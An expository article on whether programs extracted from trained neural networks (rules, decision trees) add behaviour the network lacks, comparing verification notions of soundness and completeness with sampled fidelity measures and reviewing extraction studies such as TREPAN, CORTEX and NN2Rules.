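# Checking whether symbolic programs extracted from neural networks add behaviour the network does not have

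## What it means for an extracted program to add behaviour

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into something people can read, such as a list of if-then rules, a decision tree, an automaton (a machine that steps between a limited number of states) or ordinary code. The network itself is hard to read because its behaviour comes from a mass of numerical weights. The extracted program is useful only as far as it matches the network. It may leave out something the network does, or it may add behaviour the network does not have, which misleads anyone who studies the program to learn about the network. Neural network verification, the field concerned with proving properties of networks mathematically, has a requirement, which one textbook calls completeness, that rules out added behaviour.

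*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a network as a graph. Each node performs one operation on the numbers it receives and passes on the result, so the whole graph computes a function from lists of real numbers to lists of real numbers. Affine nodes multiply each input by a fixed weight, add up the products and add a constant. Other nodes apply an activation function, without which each output of the network would be just a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A very popular activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as relu(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and outputs 0 otherwise. A network built from affine nodes and ReLUs is piecewise linear. Another activation function is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1.

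Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) survey 132 extraction methods in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* and sort them by how much of the network they examine. Decompositional methods read the weights and other internal parameters. Pedagogical methods, nearly half of the total, treat the network as an oracle, which means they send it inputs and build a program that imitates its outputs. A pedagogical method could add behaviour because it has the network's outputs for only finitely many inputs, and its program has to generalise to the rest. A decompositional method has access to the whole function but may still simplify it. Wurm (2025) points out in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that many extraction methods rely on heuristics that involve randomness and over-approximation.

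### Two requirements on an encoding

To prove something about a network, a verifier writes the network as a logical formula and gives it to a solver, which is software that either finds values satisfying the formula or proves that there are none. The resulting proof is about the formula, and whether it also holds for the network depends on how closely the two correspond. Albarghouthi states this correspondence using the network's input-output relation, the set of all pairs of an input and the output the network computes from it. For the function f(x) = x + 1, the relation consists of all pairs of the form (a, a + 1), such as (2.5, 3.5).

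The formula has variables for the input, the output and the nodes in between. A choice of values that makes the formula true is called a model. An encoding is *sound* if every input-output pair in the network's relation appears in some model, so the formula covers everything the network does. It is *complete* if the input and output values in every model form a pair in that relation. Albarghouthi says informally that a complete encoding "does not introduce new behaviors".

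One of the book's examples is a network with two inputs, a and b, and two computing nodes. The first node computes 2a + b and the second applies a ReLU to the result, so the network computes relu(2a + b). In the formula, the first node becomes an equation. The ReLU becomes two implications: if the node's input is above 0, its output equals its input; if the node's input is 0 or less, its output is 0. Further equations set each node's output equal to the next node's input. This encoding is sound and complete, and the same construction works for any network whose nodes are piecewise linear, provided that linear conditions define the pieces. The formula's length grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

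The sigmoid is where completeness fails. Linear arithmetic has no way to express the exponential function, so Albarghouthi boxes the curve in. The sigmoid always increases, and therefore its values at a few chosen points bound its values between those points. With −1, 0 and 1 as the points, the formula consists of four implications:

- for inputs of −1 or less, the output is between 0 and 0.26;
- for inputs from −1 to 0, between 0.26 and 0.5;
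- for inputs from 0 to 1, between 0.5 and 0.73;
- for inputs above 1, between 0.73 and 1.

At input 2 the sigmoid's value is about 0.88. The formula accepts 0.88, but it also accepts 0.75 and 0.99, so the pairs (2, 0.75) and (2, 0.99) are behaviours that the encoding has and the sigmoid lacks. The encoding is sound because every true value falls inside its box, but incomplete because the boxes also contain false values. (Rounding the bounds to two decimals, as above, makes this slightly untrue because the first line excludes σ(−1), which is about 0.269. An implementation has to round its upper bounds up.) Using more points makes the boxes smaller and the approximation better, but a finite number of boxes always leaves some room around a curve that never stops rising.

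### The extracted program as the encoding

Nothing in these definitions requires the encoding to be a formula for a solver. An extracted program can take the formula's place. Write N for the network and P for the program, and let

For a network $N$ and a program $P$ extracted from it, let $R_N = \{(x, y) : y = N(x)\}$ and $R_P = \{(x, y) : P \text{ produces or permits } y \text{ on input } x\}$.

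The program is complete if $R_P \subseteq R_N$ and sound if $R_N \subseteq R_P$. A pair in $R_P$ but not in $R_N$ is an added behaviour, and a pair in $R_N$ but not in $R_P$ is a missed behaviour.

Suppose an extraction method run on relu(2a + b) returns the rule "if a and b are at least 0, output 2a + b". The rule is correct where it applies, because 2a + b cannot be negative there and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. A rule set that has to answer on every input also needs a default rule for the remaining cases, such as "otherwise output 0". On the input (1, −1), the network outputs 2 − 1 = 1 but the program outputs 0, so the pair of (1, −1) with 0 is an added behaviour.

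The default rule is correct when 2a + b is 0 or negative, but it gives the wrong output when 2a + b is positive and either a or b is negative. The inputs it gets wrong make up a quarter of the plane, and a quarter of any square centred on the origin.

A looser rule is "if a and b are at least 0, the output is at least 0". It is true of the network on every input, but at (1, 1), where the network outputs 3, it also permits 0, 7 and 1000. By the definition, these other outputs are added behaviours. Completeness therefore rejects the loose rule, which is true but vague, as well as the default rule, which is false of the network. There is reason to reject the loose rule even though nobody would call it an error, because it doesn't show what the network outputs at (1, 1), and anyone searching it for alarming outputs will find many that the network does not produce.

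### When adding and missing go together, and when they come apart

Some programs, such as decision trees and rule lists with a default rule, give exactly one output on every input. If the network does too, each input where the two disagree produces exactly one added behaviour and one missed behaviour. At such an input x, the pair (x, P(x)) is added because it is not in the network's relation, and (x, N(x)) is missed because it is not in the program's relation. At (1, −1), for example, the program's output of 0 is added and the network's output of 1 is missed.

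Such a program therefore cannot add behaviour without also missing some of the network's. If it adds nothing, its output at every x is the network's output at x, so the two functions are equal. For programs of this kind, completeness is enough to guarantee that the program matches the network exactly.

Requiring an extracted program to equal its network on every input is a very strong condition. Albarghouthi considers a similar case, in which an engineer wants to replace an image classifier with a smaller and faster network. He thinks it "highly unlikely in practice" that the two would choose the same class for every possible image. Requiring this is also rather pointless, because most combinations of pixels are meaningless. His alternative starts from a finite set of real images and allows small changes of brightness. The two networks must then agree on each image even when they are given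 different variants of it, which demands some robustness as well as agreement. The set of inputs is still infinite, but it contains only variants of real images.

His example also compares only classes, not the scores behind them. This is a second choice we have to make before we can say whether a program adds behaviour. Most of the methods that Ciatto and colleagues survey apply only to classifiers. If we define the output as the class, a program that gets every class right adds no behaviour, even if all its scores are wrong.

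A program that may give no answer can miss the network's behaviour without adding any of its own. Suppose the default rule is deleted from the example, and the remaining rule, "if a and b are at least 0, output 2a + b", is run as a partial program. At (1, −1) it produces nothing, so it misses the network's output of 1 but adds nothing in its place. It is complete but not sound. Completeness alone is easy to achieve with partial programs, since a program with no rules is perfectly complete. A claim that a partial program adds nothing therefore needs to come with a figure for how much of the input space the program covers. Partial programs do occur in the literature. For example, the forms that Ciatto and colleagues list include decision tables, which may leave out some combinations of conditions.

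A program can also add behaviour without missing any, if it permits several outputs for one input. When neither a nor b is negative, the loose rule permits the network's output and infinitely many others, so on those inputs it is sound and incomplete, like the boxes around the sigmoid. The trivial extreme in this direction is a rule that permits every output on every input, which misses nothing.

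A third cause is a difference in domain. Suppose the extracted program is a table with four lines: (0, 0) gives 0, (0, 1) gives 1, (1, 0) gives 2 and (1, 1) gives 3. The declared domain is the set of inputs on which someone claims the program matches the network. If it consists of those four points, the table equals the network. Over the whole plane, the table still adds nothing, but it misses almost everything. Now suppose instead that a and b are sensor readings that are never negative. The program with the default "otherwise output 0" is exactly right on that domain because the default is never used, but it becomes wrong again when given a negative reading. If a program also gives outputs for inputs the network cannot take, such as a reading marked "unknown", each of those outputs is an added behaviour with no corresponding missed behaviour.

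Whether a program adds behaviour also depends on which version of the network it is compared with. Encodings usually treat inputs and weights as real numbers, while a network in use runs on finite-precision arithmetic. Albarghouthi cites a result by Jia and Rinard that networks verified over the reals may not be robust at the level of bits. Similarly, a program that adds no behaviour to the real-valued network could add a little to the network as it actually runs.

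For some networks, whether an extracted program adds behaviour depends on what counts as one output. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) study networks that take a set of known facts and return a set of predicted ones, and they extract rules that derive facts in the same way. Suppose the network predicts two facts and the rules derive only one of them. Morris and colleagues count each fact separately, so the rules miss one behaviour and add none. If the whole set were the output, the one-fact set would be a wrong answer, and the rules would both add a behaviour and miss one. Counting by facts therefore allows a rule set to be incomplete even when the network predicts everything the rules derive. According to Morris and colleagues, the rules extracted from two earlier models, Neural-LP and DRUM, can derive facts that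 the model does not predict and can fail to derive facts that it does.

### Rules as constraints and rules as programs

So far we have treated the rule "if a and b are at least 0, output 2a + b" as a small program. Wurm instead defines a rule as a statement of the form φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where φ is a condition on the input and ψ is a condition on the output. The rule applies to the network N if the implication holds for every input x. Such a rule is a constraint, and a set of these rules permits any input-output pair that violates none of them.

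The two readings differ on inputs the rule does not cover. At (1, −1), the condition "a and b are at least 0" is false, and an implication with a false condition is true whatever follows it. Read as a constraint, the rule therefore permits any number there, including 1, 0 and −40. Read as a partial program, it produces no output there. The same rule is therefore sound but incomplete on the first reading, and complete but unsound on the second.

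| Extracted program | Reading | Added behaviour | Missed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a, b ≥ 0, output 2a + b | Partial program | None | All pairs with a or b below 0 |
| If a, b ≥ 0, output 2a + b | Constraint | Every wrong output where a or b is below 0 | None |
| The same, with "otherwise output 0" | Either | 0 at (1, −1), and likewise on a quarter of the plane | 1 at (1, −1), and likewise |
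| If a, b ≥ 0, output at least 0 | Partial program | 7 at (1, 1), and so on | All pairs with a or b below 0 |
| If a, b ≥ 0, output at least 0 | Constraint | 7 at (1, 1), and so on; every wrong output where a or b is below 0 | None |

Only the version with a default rule gets the same verdict either way, because it fixes exactly one output for every input. (A rule set with that property is what Wurm calls exhaustive.)

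The effect of adding a rule also depends on how the rules are read. A new constraint can only remove permitted pairs, so it may remove added behaviour but may also cause missed behaviour. The program of Morris and colleagues instead outputs every fact that any of its rules derives, so a new rule can only add facts, which may fix missed behaviour but may also cause added behaviour. Anyone repairing a rule set therefore needs to know which reading applies.

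Albarghouthi's formulas follow the constraint reading. The ReLU encoding is exact because its two implications together cover every input and fix the output in each case. Without the second implication, which covers inputs of 0 or less, the formula would still allow everything the ReLU does, but it would also allow any output for those inputs. Extraction papers more often use the program reading. Ciatto and colleagues, for example, expect extracted knowledge to work as a predictor that users can query just as they would the original.

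### What carries over to the network

If the program misses none of the network's pairs (soundness), a proof that every pair in $R_P$ has some property also covers the network. If the program adds no pairs (completeness), any pair in $R_P$ that lacks the property also belongs to the network, so the counterexample is genuine. This is why Albarghouthi ties soundness to finding proofs and completeness to finding counterexamples, and writes that approximating an activation function from outside means giving up on counterexamples.

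The boxes are enough to prove, correctly, that the sigmoid's output is above 0.7 whenever its input is above 1. The sigmoid's output is also above 0.8 whenever its input is above 1.5, because σ(1.5) is about 0.82, but this can't be proved from the formula. The formula permits an output of 0.75 at input 2, and a solver would report that pair as a counterexample.

With the default rule, a property of the program may not hold for the network, or vice versa. A reader could easily see from the rules that the program outputs 0 whenever b is negative, but the network outputs 1 at (1, −1). The network's output is never less than 2a + b, because a ReLU never lowers its input, but at the same point 2a + b is 1 and the program outputs 0.

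An invented counterexample does little harm if it concerns a single input. Anyone who has the network can run it on (1, −1), see a 1 and discard the false alarm, whereas a missed behaviour leaves nothing in the program to check. But people rarely extract a program to look up single inputs, because they can run the network for that. Ciatto and colleagues list, among the purposes of extraction, letting users find patterns of input on which the network goes wrong and patterns on which it is right for unethical reasons. A pattern covers many inputs, possibly infinitely many, so a few runs of the network cannot confirm that the pattern belongs to the network, but a demonstration that the program adds no behaviour would.

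### The same words with other meanings

Research on rule extraction swaps the meanings that Albarghouthi's book gives to "sound" and "complete". Morris and colleagues call a rule set sound for a network if, on every dataset, the network predicts every fact that the rules derive, and complete if the rules derive every fact that the network predicts. Soundness in their sense is therefore the requirement that the rules add nothing, which the textbook calls completeness. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, keep these definitions and call a rule set equivalent to the network if it is both sound and complete. They explain that soundness matters because, without it, the rules may not express why the network made its prediction.

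The exchange arises because a sound system in logic is one whose conclusions can be trusted, and the two uses of the term concern different conclusions. For Morris and colleagues, the conclusions are the facts that the rules derive, which can be trusted only if the rules add nothing. A verifier produces proofs about all of the network's behaviour, so its encoding must not miss any of that behaviour.

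The study of process calculi uses the words as Morris and colleagues do. Process calculi are small formal languages for describing processes that run side by side and exchange messages, and researchers compare two of them by translating one into the other. A widely used list of conditions for a valid translation comes from Gorla. As van Glabbeek (2018), in *On the Validity of Encodings of the Synchronous in the Asynchronous π-calculus*, restates it, there are five:

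1. Compositionality: the translation of a compound term comes from the translations of its parts in a fixed way.
2. Name invariance: renaming things in the source changes the translation only by a corresponding renaming.
3. Operational correspondence, which has two halves. Completeness: whatever the source can do, the translation can match. Soundness: whatever state the translation reaches, it can go on from there to a state that matches something the source can reach.
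4. Divergence reflection: if the translation can run forever, so can the source.
5. Success sensitiveness: the translation can reach a marked state of success exactly when the source can.

The soundness half of the third condition forbids additions. Peters (2015), in *OperationalCorrespondence*, a machine-checked theory of these conditions, writes that operational soundness "ensures that the encoding does not introduce new behaviour", which is nearly how Albarghouthi describes completeness. Behaviour here means steps of execution as well as results, so there are stricter and weaker versions of soundness. Peters (2019) explains in *Comparing Process Calculi Using Encodings* that in the strict version, every state the translation reaches must itself match a state of the source. The weaker version, the one in Gorla's list, allows intermediate states in which the translation is partway through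 imitating a step.

| Source | Name for "adds nothing" | Name for "misses nothing" |
|---|---|---|
| Albarghouthi | Completeness | Soundness |
| Morris and colleagues; Morris and Horrocks | Soundness | Completeness |
| Gorla's criteria, in van Glabbeek | Operational soundness | Operational completeness |

Whether an extracted program adds behaviour depends partly on which states or outputs count as the same. Operational correspondence is defined relative to a relation that settles this, and Peters proves that if all states of the target language count as the same, every translation passes. An extracted program can pass just as trivially. If outputs within 10 of each other count as equal, the loose rule's 7 at (1, 1) matches the network's 3 and is no longer an added behaviour. The classification of endless runs also depends on the definition used. A network without loops always finishes, but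 code extracted from it may contain a loop that never ends on some input. If only input-output pairs are compared, this is a missed behaviour because the input has no output, whereas under Gorla's fourth condition the endless run would count as something the translation introduced.

Verification researchers also use "complete verification" for the whole family of constraint-based techniques. Wurm warns that in the rule extraction literature, "fidelity" and "completeness" often refer to agreement with the training data rather than with the network, so he chooses other terms. The difference matters wherever the network's output differs from the training data. If the training data gave 0 for (1, −1), the default rule would agree with the data there, but its 0 would still be an added behaviour because the network outputs 1.

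## Measuring agreement on sampled inputs

The usual check on an extracted program is to run it and the source network on the same inputs and count how often they agree. The share of tested inputs on which the two give the same output is the program's fidelity. For a network $N$, a program $P$ and test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } P(x_i) = N(x_i)}{m}.$$

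If a program gives exactly one answer on every input, a fidelity of 94% means it added behaviour on 6% of the tested inputs. It may also have added behaviour on the untested inputs, which usually far outnumber the tested ones, because it answers on those too.

### TREPAN

In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree by sending queries to a network. In a decision tree, yes-or-no questions about the input lead down to a leaf, and the leaf holds the answer. TREPAN never looks at the network's weights. It works as follows, with the settings from the experiments:

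1. The network classifies the training examples, and its answers replace the true labels.
2. The algorithm picks the leaf where a further question promises most. It scores each leaf by reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive there and fidelity is the estimated agreement on those inputs.
3. It gathers at least 1,000 inputs that arrive at the leaf and chooses the question that best separates the network's classes. Where the training data run short, it generates more inputs and has the network classify them. A question can be a single condition or take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold".
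4. It leaves a leaf alone once it is about 95% confident that the network puts at least 95% of the inputs arriving there in one class. It stops altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

The last step allows some added behaviour by design. A leaf can pass if the network gives a different class to one in twenty of the inputs that reach it. Once the tree reaches its limit of 15 questions, the remaining leaves don't have to meet that standard.

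Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on examples that they had held back from training:

| Dataset | Examples | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a kind of DNA sequence) | 468 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 435 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

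On the promoter data, the tree agreed with the true labels more often than with the network it was meant to describe. The tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of the examples, and the network was 3 points more accurate. If the task is a choice between promoter and non-promoter, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the network alone was right on about 8.7% of the examples and the tree alone on about 5.7%. The tree therefore corrected the network in roughly two out of five disagreements. These corrections are still added behaviours, and they would hide the network's mistakes from anyone reading the tree to find them.

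### Agreement with the network and accuracy about the world

A tree can also match its network closely but predict the data poorly. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) tested this with a linear formula, instead of a tree, fitted to a network's outputs. The networks predict numbers, so the paper measures agreement with R², the share of variation that a model accounts for (1 is a perfect fit). On medical insurance costs, the formula reached an R² of 0.92 against the network but only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network reached 0.87 against the actual costs, and a linear formula fitted directly to them reached 0.78.

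The 0.67 is surprisingly low. If both linear formulas were least-squares fits to the same inputs, the gap between 0.78 and 0.67 would mean that about 85% of the network's error was linear in the inputs, and a trained network should have learned most of that linear part. The figure therefore deserves some caution, but the distinction doesn't depend on its exact value.

Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of the income range. The linear formula's agreement with the network was about 0.65 in that range and about the same in the top tenth of incomes, but fell to 0.289 in the bottom tenth. The formula predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle range and more accurately in the top tenth, even though agreement was similar in both. Accuracy and fidelity therefore can't substitute for each other, and only fidelity bears on whether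 the program adds behaviour.

### Silence and wrong answers

Fidelity has a further ambiguity when a program may give no answer. Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025), in *CORTEX*, compared six extraction methods on eight public datasets, with 100 repetitions for each of two network designs. CORTEX is their own method, which builds a decision tree and turns it into rules. They also reported what they call completeness, meaning the share of samples that at least one rule covers. (This is a different sense from Albarghouthi's, and "coverage" is a clearer word for it.)

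Four of the six methods covered every sample. REFNE, an older method that allows at most three conditions in a rule, covered 99% of the samples on a credit dataset but only 1.4% on a dataset of waveforms and none at all on a dataset of mushrooms, where it produced no rules. Kopanja and colleagues divide the number of agreements by the number of all samples, so an uncovered sample counts against fidelity just as a wrong answer does. Subtracting fidelity from coverage separates the two, provided that the rules give one answer wherever they apply:

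| Method and dataset | Covered | Fidelity | Samples with added behaviour | Samples with missed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFNE, mushrooms | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| REFNE, page blocks | 35.3% | 34.3% | 1.0% | 65.7% |
| REFNE, yeast | 28.7% | 13.4% | 15.3% | 86.6% |
| RxREN, page blocks | 100% | 11.1% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| CORTEX, page blocks | 100% | 97.9% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

On page blocks, a task of classifying parts of a printed page, REFNE had a fidelity of 34.3% and CORTEX 97.9%, yet REFNE added behaviour on fewer of the samples. REFNE's fidelity was low because it gave no answer on most samples. RxREN, another rule extractor, also had low fidelity, but it answered on every sample and nearly always disagreed with the network. The fidelity of a partial program is therefore a poor measure of added behaviour unless its coverage is also reported.

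CORTEX's fidelity ranged from 83.6% to 99.9% across the eight datasets, and TREPAN's from 40.9% to 98.8%. An ordinary decision tree scored 100% on all eight. Kopanja and colleagues built the programs from the test data, labelled by the network, and then apparently scored them on the same data. A tree that can keep splitting will memorise such a set, so its perfect score doesn't show that it would agree with the network on fresh inputs. They also added random noise to the inputs, which could have served as a fresh test, but they compared the rules' new answers with the rules' old answers, not with the network's.

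### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 fresh inputs independently from some distribution, and the program agrees with the network on all of them. Let $p$ be the probability that another input from the same distribution would produce a disagreement. The chance of 1,000 agreements in a row is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls below 5% once

$$p > 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003.$$

The 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is therefore about 0.3%. For other sample sizes, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of samples.

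Suppose the inputs consist of 30 yes-or-no features, and the tester samples every combination with equal probability. There are $2^{30}$ combinations, or about 1.07 billion, and 0.3% of them is about 3.2 million. The program could therefore match the network on all 1,000 samples and still add behaviour on 3.2 million inputs. If it adds behaviour on only one input, the test has about one chance in a million of finding it. Bringing the bound below a single input would take about 3.2 billion samples with no disagreement, three times the number of inputs. Testing every input once would take fewer tests and give a definite answer.

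Many published tests are much smaller than this. For the heart-disease data, Craven and Shavlik split the 303 patients into ten groups and tested each tree on the one group it had not seen, which held about 30 patients. A tree that matched its network on all 30 could still disagree with it on 9.5% of patients.

The calculation also assumes that the tester fixed the program before drawing the sample. If the tester instead tries 100 candidate programs on the same 1,000 inputs and keeps one with a perfect score, any of the 100 could have matched by luck, which raises the bound from 0.3% to about 0.76%. The bound does not apply if the tester reuses the inputs from which the program was built, as in the CORTEX comparison.

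More samples can make the bound arbitrarily small, but never zero if the input space is too large to enumerate. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) draw the same contrast for machine learning in general: optimisation methods can provide formal certificates, which heuristic methods cannot, but they are hard to scale.

### The bound belongs to a distribution

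A tester who compares the network relu(2a + b) with the rule that has the default "otherwise output 0" will find a fidelity of about 75% if they sample evenly from a square centred on the origin. If they sample only non-negative readings, they will find 100% for the same network and rule, however long the test runs.

A bound on the disagreement rate under one input distribution can be extended to another if the difference between the distributions is limited. For example, if no input is more than ten times as likely in use as in testing, the disagreement rate in use is at most ten times the rate in testing, so a bound of 0.3% becomes 3%. No such factor exists if some inputs that occur in use could never occur in testing.

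*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) works through a small network layer by layer, finding the combinations of feature values that switch each unit on, until it has a list of rules for a positive answer. Any input that no rule covers gets a negative answer. Every feature is categorical (it takes one of a few fixed values), and on such inputs the full list always agrees with the network. The full list tends to be long, so Lal and Mithal also tried keeping only the rules that at least one training example satisfied.

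For a dataset on adults' incomes, this cut the list from 12,802 rules to 553. Fidelity on test examples fell only from 100% to 99.2%, and Lal and Mithal conclude that such lists "can be safely pruned". But each of the 12,249 deleted rules covered some input on which the network's answer is positive, and the default now answers negative there. The rules do not overlap, so the program's answer has changed on at least 12,249 inputs. The short list therefore adds behaviour on at least 11% of the 108,864 possible combinations of feature values. Disagreement on the test examples was only 0.8% because the method removes rules that people like those in the training data do not satisfy. The lower figure is the relevant one if the program will only be used to describe the network's treatment of such people, but the 11% matters to someone searching the rules for odd behaviour.

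The short lists did worst on the examples that the network misclassified, which is where a reader would most want them to match the network. On a dataset of nursery-school applications, deleting 38 of 280 rules left fidelity at 98.5% overall, but at 53.1% on the test examples that the network misclassified. These examples made up only 1.2% of the test set but accounted for over a third of all disagreements.

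### Where trees and rule lists add behaviour

The pruned lists add behaviour through their default rule. Decision trees have no default rule, but they also produce an output for every input, even in regions where the algorithm had few or no examples. Ciatto and colleagues explain that this is because a tree divides the whole input space among its leaves. In an ordinary tree-building algorithm, every question splits the remaining examples, so each level has less data than the one above, and the lowest leaves may be based on only a handful of examples.

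When few training examples reach a leaf, TREPAN adds generated inputs, which can combine feature values that never occur together in practice. It draws each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject only to the tests on the path to the leaf. If the features include sex and pregnancy, it can produce pregnant men. The network will classify these inputs too, and the tree may use some of its few tests to match the network on them. If the generated inputs leave out a combination that does occur, nothing makes the tree match the network on it.

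Extracted rules can match a network on all valid inputs and still differ from it on impossible ones. Lal and Mithal illustrate their method with a network that classifies tomatoes as ripe or not ripe from five binary inputs (red, yellow, small, medium and big). The extracted rules classify a tomato as ripe if it is red and either medium or big, which matches the network for every tomato with one colour and one size. But when only red, yellow and small are 1, the network's formula gives "ripe" and the rules give "not ripe". This difference counts as added behaviour only if the declared domain includes such inputs, for instance because a faulty form can send both colours.

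CORTEX's rule for labelling leaves can itself add behaviour. CORTEX is designed for data in which some classes are rare, so it penalises mistakes about rare classes more heavily and gives each leaf the label with the lowest total penalty. Suppose that the network puts 90% of all inputs in class A and 10% in class B. By default, the penalty is 10 for calling a B an A and about 1.1 for calling an A a B. A leaf that holds eight As and one B is then labelled B, because the total penalty is about 8.9 for that label and 10 for A. If the tree does not split that leaf further, it contradicts the network on eight of the nine examples. The fidelity figures suggest that this isn't common, but the design allows added behaviour in order to give rare classes more weight.

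### A guarantee about a different tree

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, handle thin leaves more carefully than TREPAN does. They fit a mixture of bell curves to the training data and can sample from it as many inputs as they like that reach any given leaf. They also prove a theorem that might seem to supply the missing guarantee that the tree adds little behaviour of its own.

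The theorem compares two trees. One is the tree $\hat T$ that the algorithm builds from $n$ samples at each step. The other, $T^*$, is the tree that the same procedure would build from unlimited samples. For any ε and δ above 0, there is a number $n$ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{P}}\bigl[\hat T(x) = T^*(x)\bigr] \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

The theorem bounds the disagreement between the extracted tree and the ideal tree, but the ideal tree may itself differ from the network by any amount. Suppose the network puts an input in class 1 if 2a + b is above 0 and in class 0 otherwise, and inputs are spread evenly over a square centred on the origin. These trees compare one feature at a time with a threshold, so they cannot reproduce the slanted boundary exactly. If the tree is limited to one comparison, the best one is whether a is above 0, and the resulting tree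 disagrees with the network on 12.5% of the square. With more samples, the extracted tree approaches this one, so its error approaches 12.5%. A larger tree would do better, but the theorem doesn't give the size needed.

The probability also refers to the fitted distribution $\mathcal{P}$, which need not resemble the inputs the network will receive, and the theorem guarantees that a sufficient $n$ exists but gives no way to calculate it. Bastani and colleagues tested how stable the trees were by extracting ten from the same model, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) that predicts diabetes risk. Pairs of extracted trees had the same question at 52% of corresponding places on average with 2,000 samples, and at 67% with 20,000. A rival method reached only 25% with 20,000 samples, but the better method was still some way from extracting a single ideal tree every time.

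For evidence about the black box itself, they rely on measured fidelity, like other researchers. They report it as an F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error into a number between 0 and 1. Trees extracted from neural networks scored 0.956 on breast cancer data, 0.997 on skin disease data and 0.842 on prostate cancer data. An ordinary tree-building algorithm scored 0.949, 0.964 and 0.820 on the same datasets.

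### Agreement that breaks down on new inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether agreement on familiar inputs carries over to unfamiliar ones in transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer processes a sequence. At each position, its attention mechanism compares a list of numbers called a query with lists called keys from other positions, and this comparison determines which of those positions it draws on. The study compared the network with copies that had simpler attention, rather than with symbolic programs. But researchers also read algorithms off such simplified copies, and one of the simplification techniques, grouping similar internal states into clusters, has long been used in rule extraction.

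The first networks learned from 200,000 training strings to correctly close brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. Friedman and colleagues then simplified the keys and queries in the second of the two layers, using 1,000 training strings to decide which information to keep. When they kept 4 of the 32 dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from it.

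Another simplification used no data. It made each position attend only to its best match instead of spreading its attention. This version stayed faithful on new patterns but not on strings nested more deeply than in training, where the original closed about 75% of the brackets correctly and the simplified version did slightly better. Like TREPAN's corrections on the promoter data, this added behaviour makes the network look better than it is, so a researcher who studied the simplified version would overestimate how well the network handles deep nesting.

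The researchers repeated the exercise with larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. These networks were trained on Java functions, and the tests included JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement was consistently lower on the unfamiliar languages. In the worst case, simplifying a single attention unit cut agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in other languages, counting only characters that the original network predicted correctly.

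Fidelity did not visibly drop on Java code with deeper nesting, or on a separate test that used a familiar verb in new combinations. The networks were also small, and the experiments simplified one component at a time, so the results don't show how much fidelity would drop for a whole extracted program. They do show that a simplification can match the network almost perfectly on familiar inputs and still disagree with it considerably on unfamiliar ones. It seems hard to predict which kinds of unfamiliar input will cause the disagreement.

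Classifiers can also behave oddly much closer to the data. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to an input that would have changed the classifier's decision. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call the changed input justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without leaving that class. An unjustified one lies in an isolated region where no training example supports the classifier's answer.

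To find the pockets, Laugel and colleagues sampled densely around each test input, out to the nearest correctly classified training example of another class, and grouped the sampled points into connected regions. They then widened the search to see whether each region joined up with a training example. Between 29% and 81% of test inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, depending on the dataset and classifier. The 81% figure came from data on criminal reoffending, where on average 26.6% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. In a second test, they ran three published explanation methods on only the inputs for which more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the resulting explanations were justified.

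The classifiers here were random forests and a support vector machine (another standard type of classifier), so the percentages may not hold for neural networks. The pockets are also part of the classifier's own behaviour, so an explanation that falls in one is still correct about that behaviour, though it may be useless to a patient or a borrower. An extracted tree that smooths over a pocket adds behaviour the classifier does not have, and a test on ordinary data will rarely include the inputs that would reveal this.

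### Whether some error is acceptable

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that better measurement can't fix this kind of explanation. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and then nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't rely on the explanation in any case.

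The first step can be challenged, because two programs can compute the same function and differ greatly in how easy they are to read. The full rule lists of Lal and Mithal are exact, so exact extraction is possible. But their 12,802 rules for a network with nine hidden units suggest that Rudin is often right in practice, since a program short enough to read will usually leave out some of what the network does.

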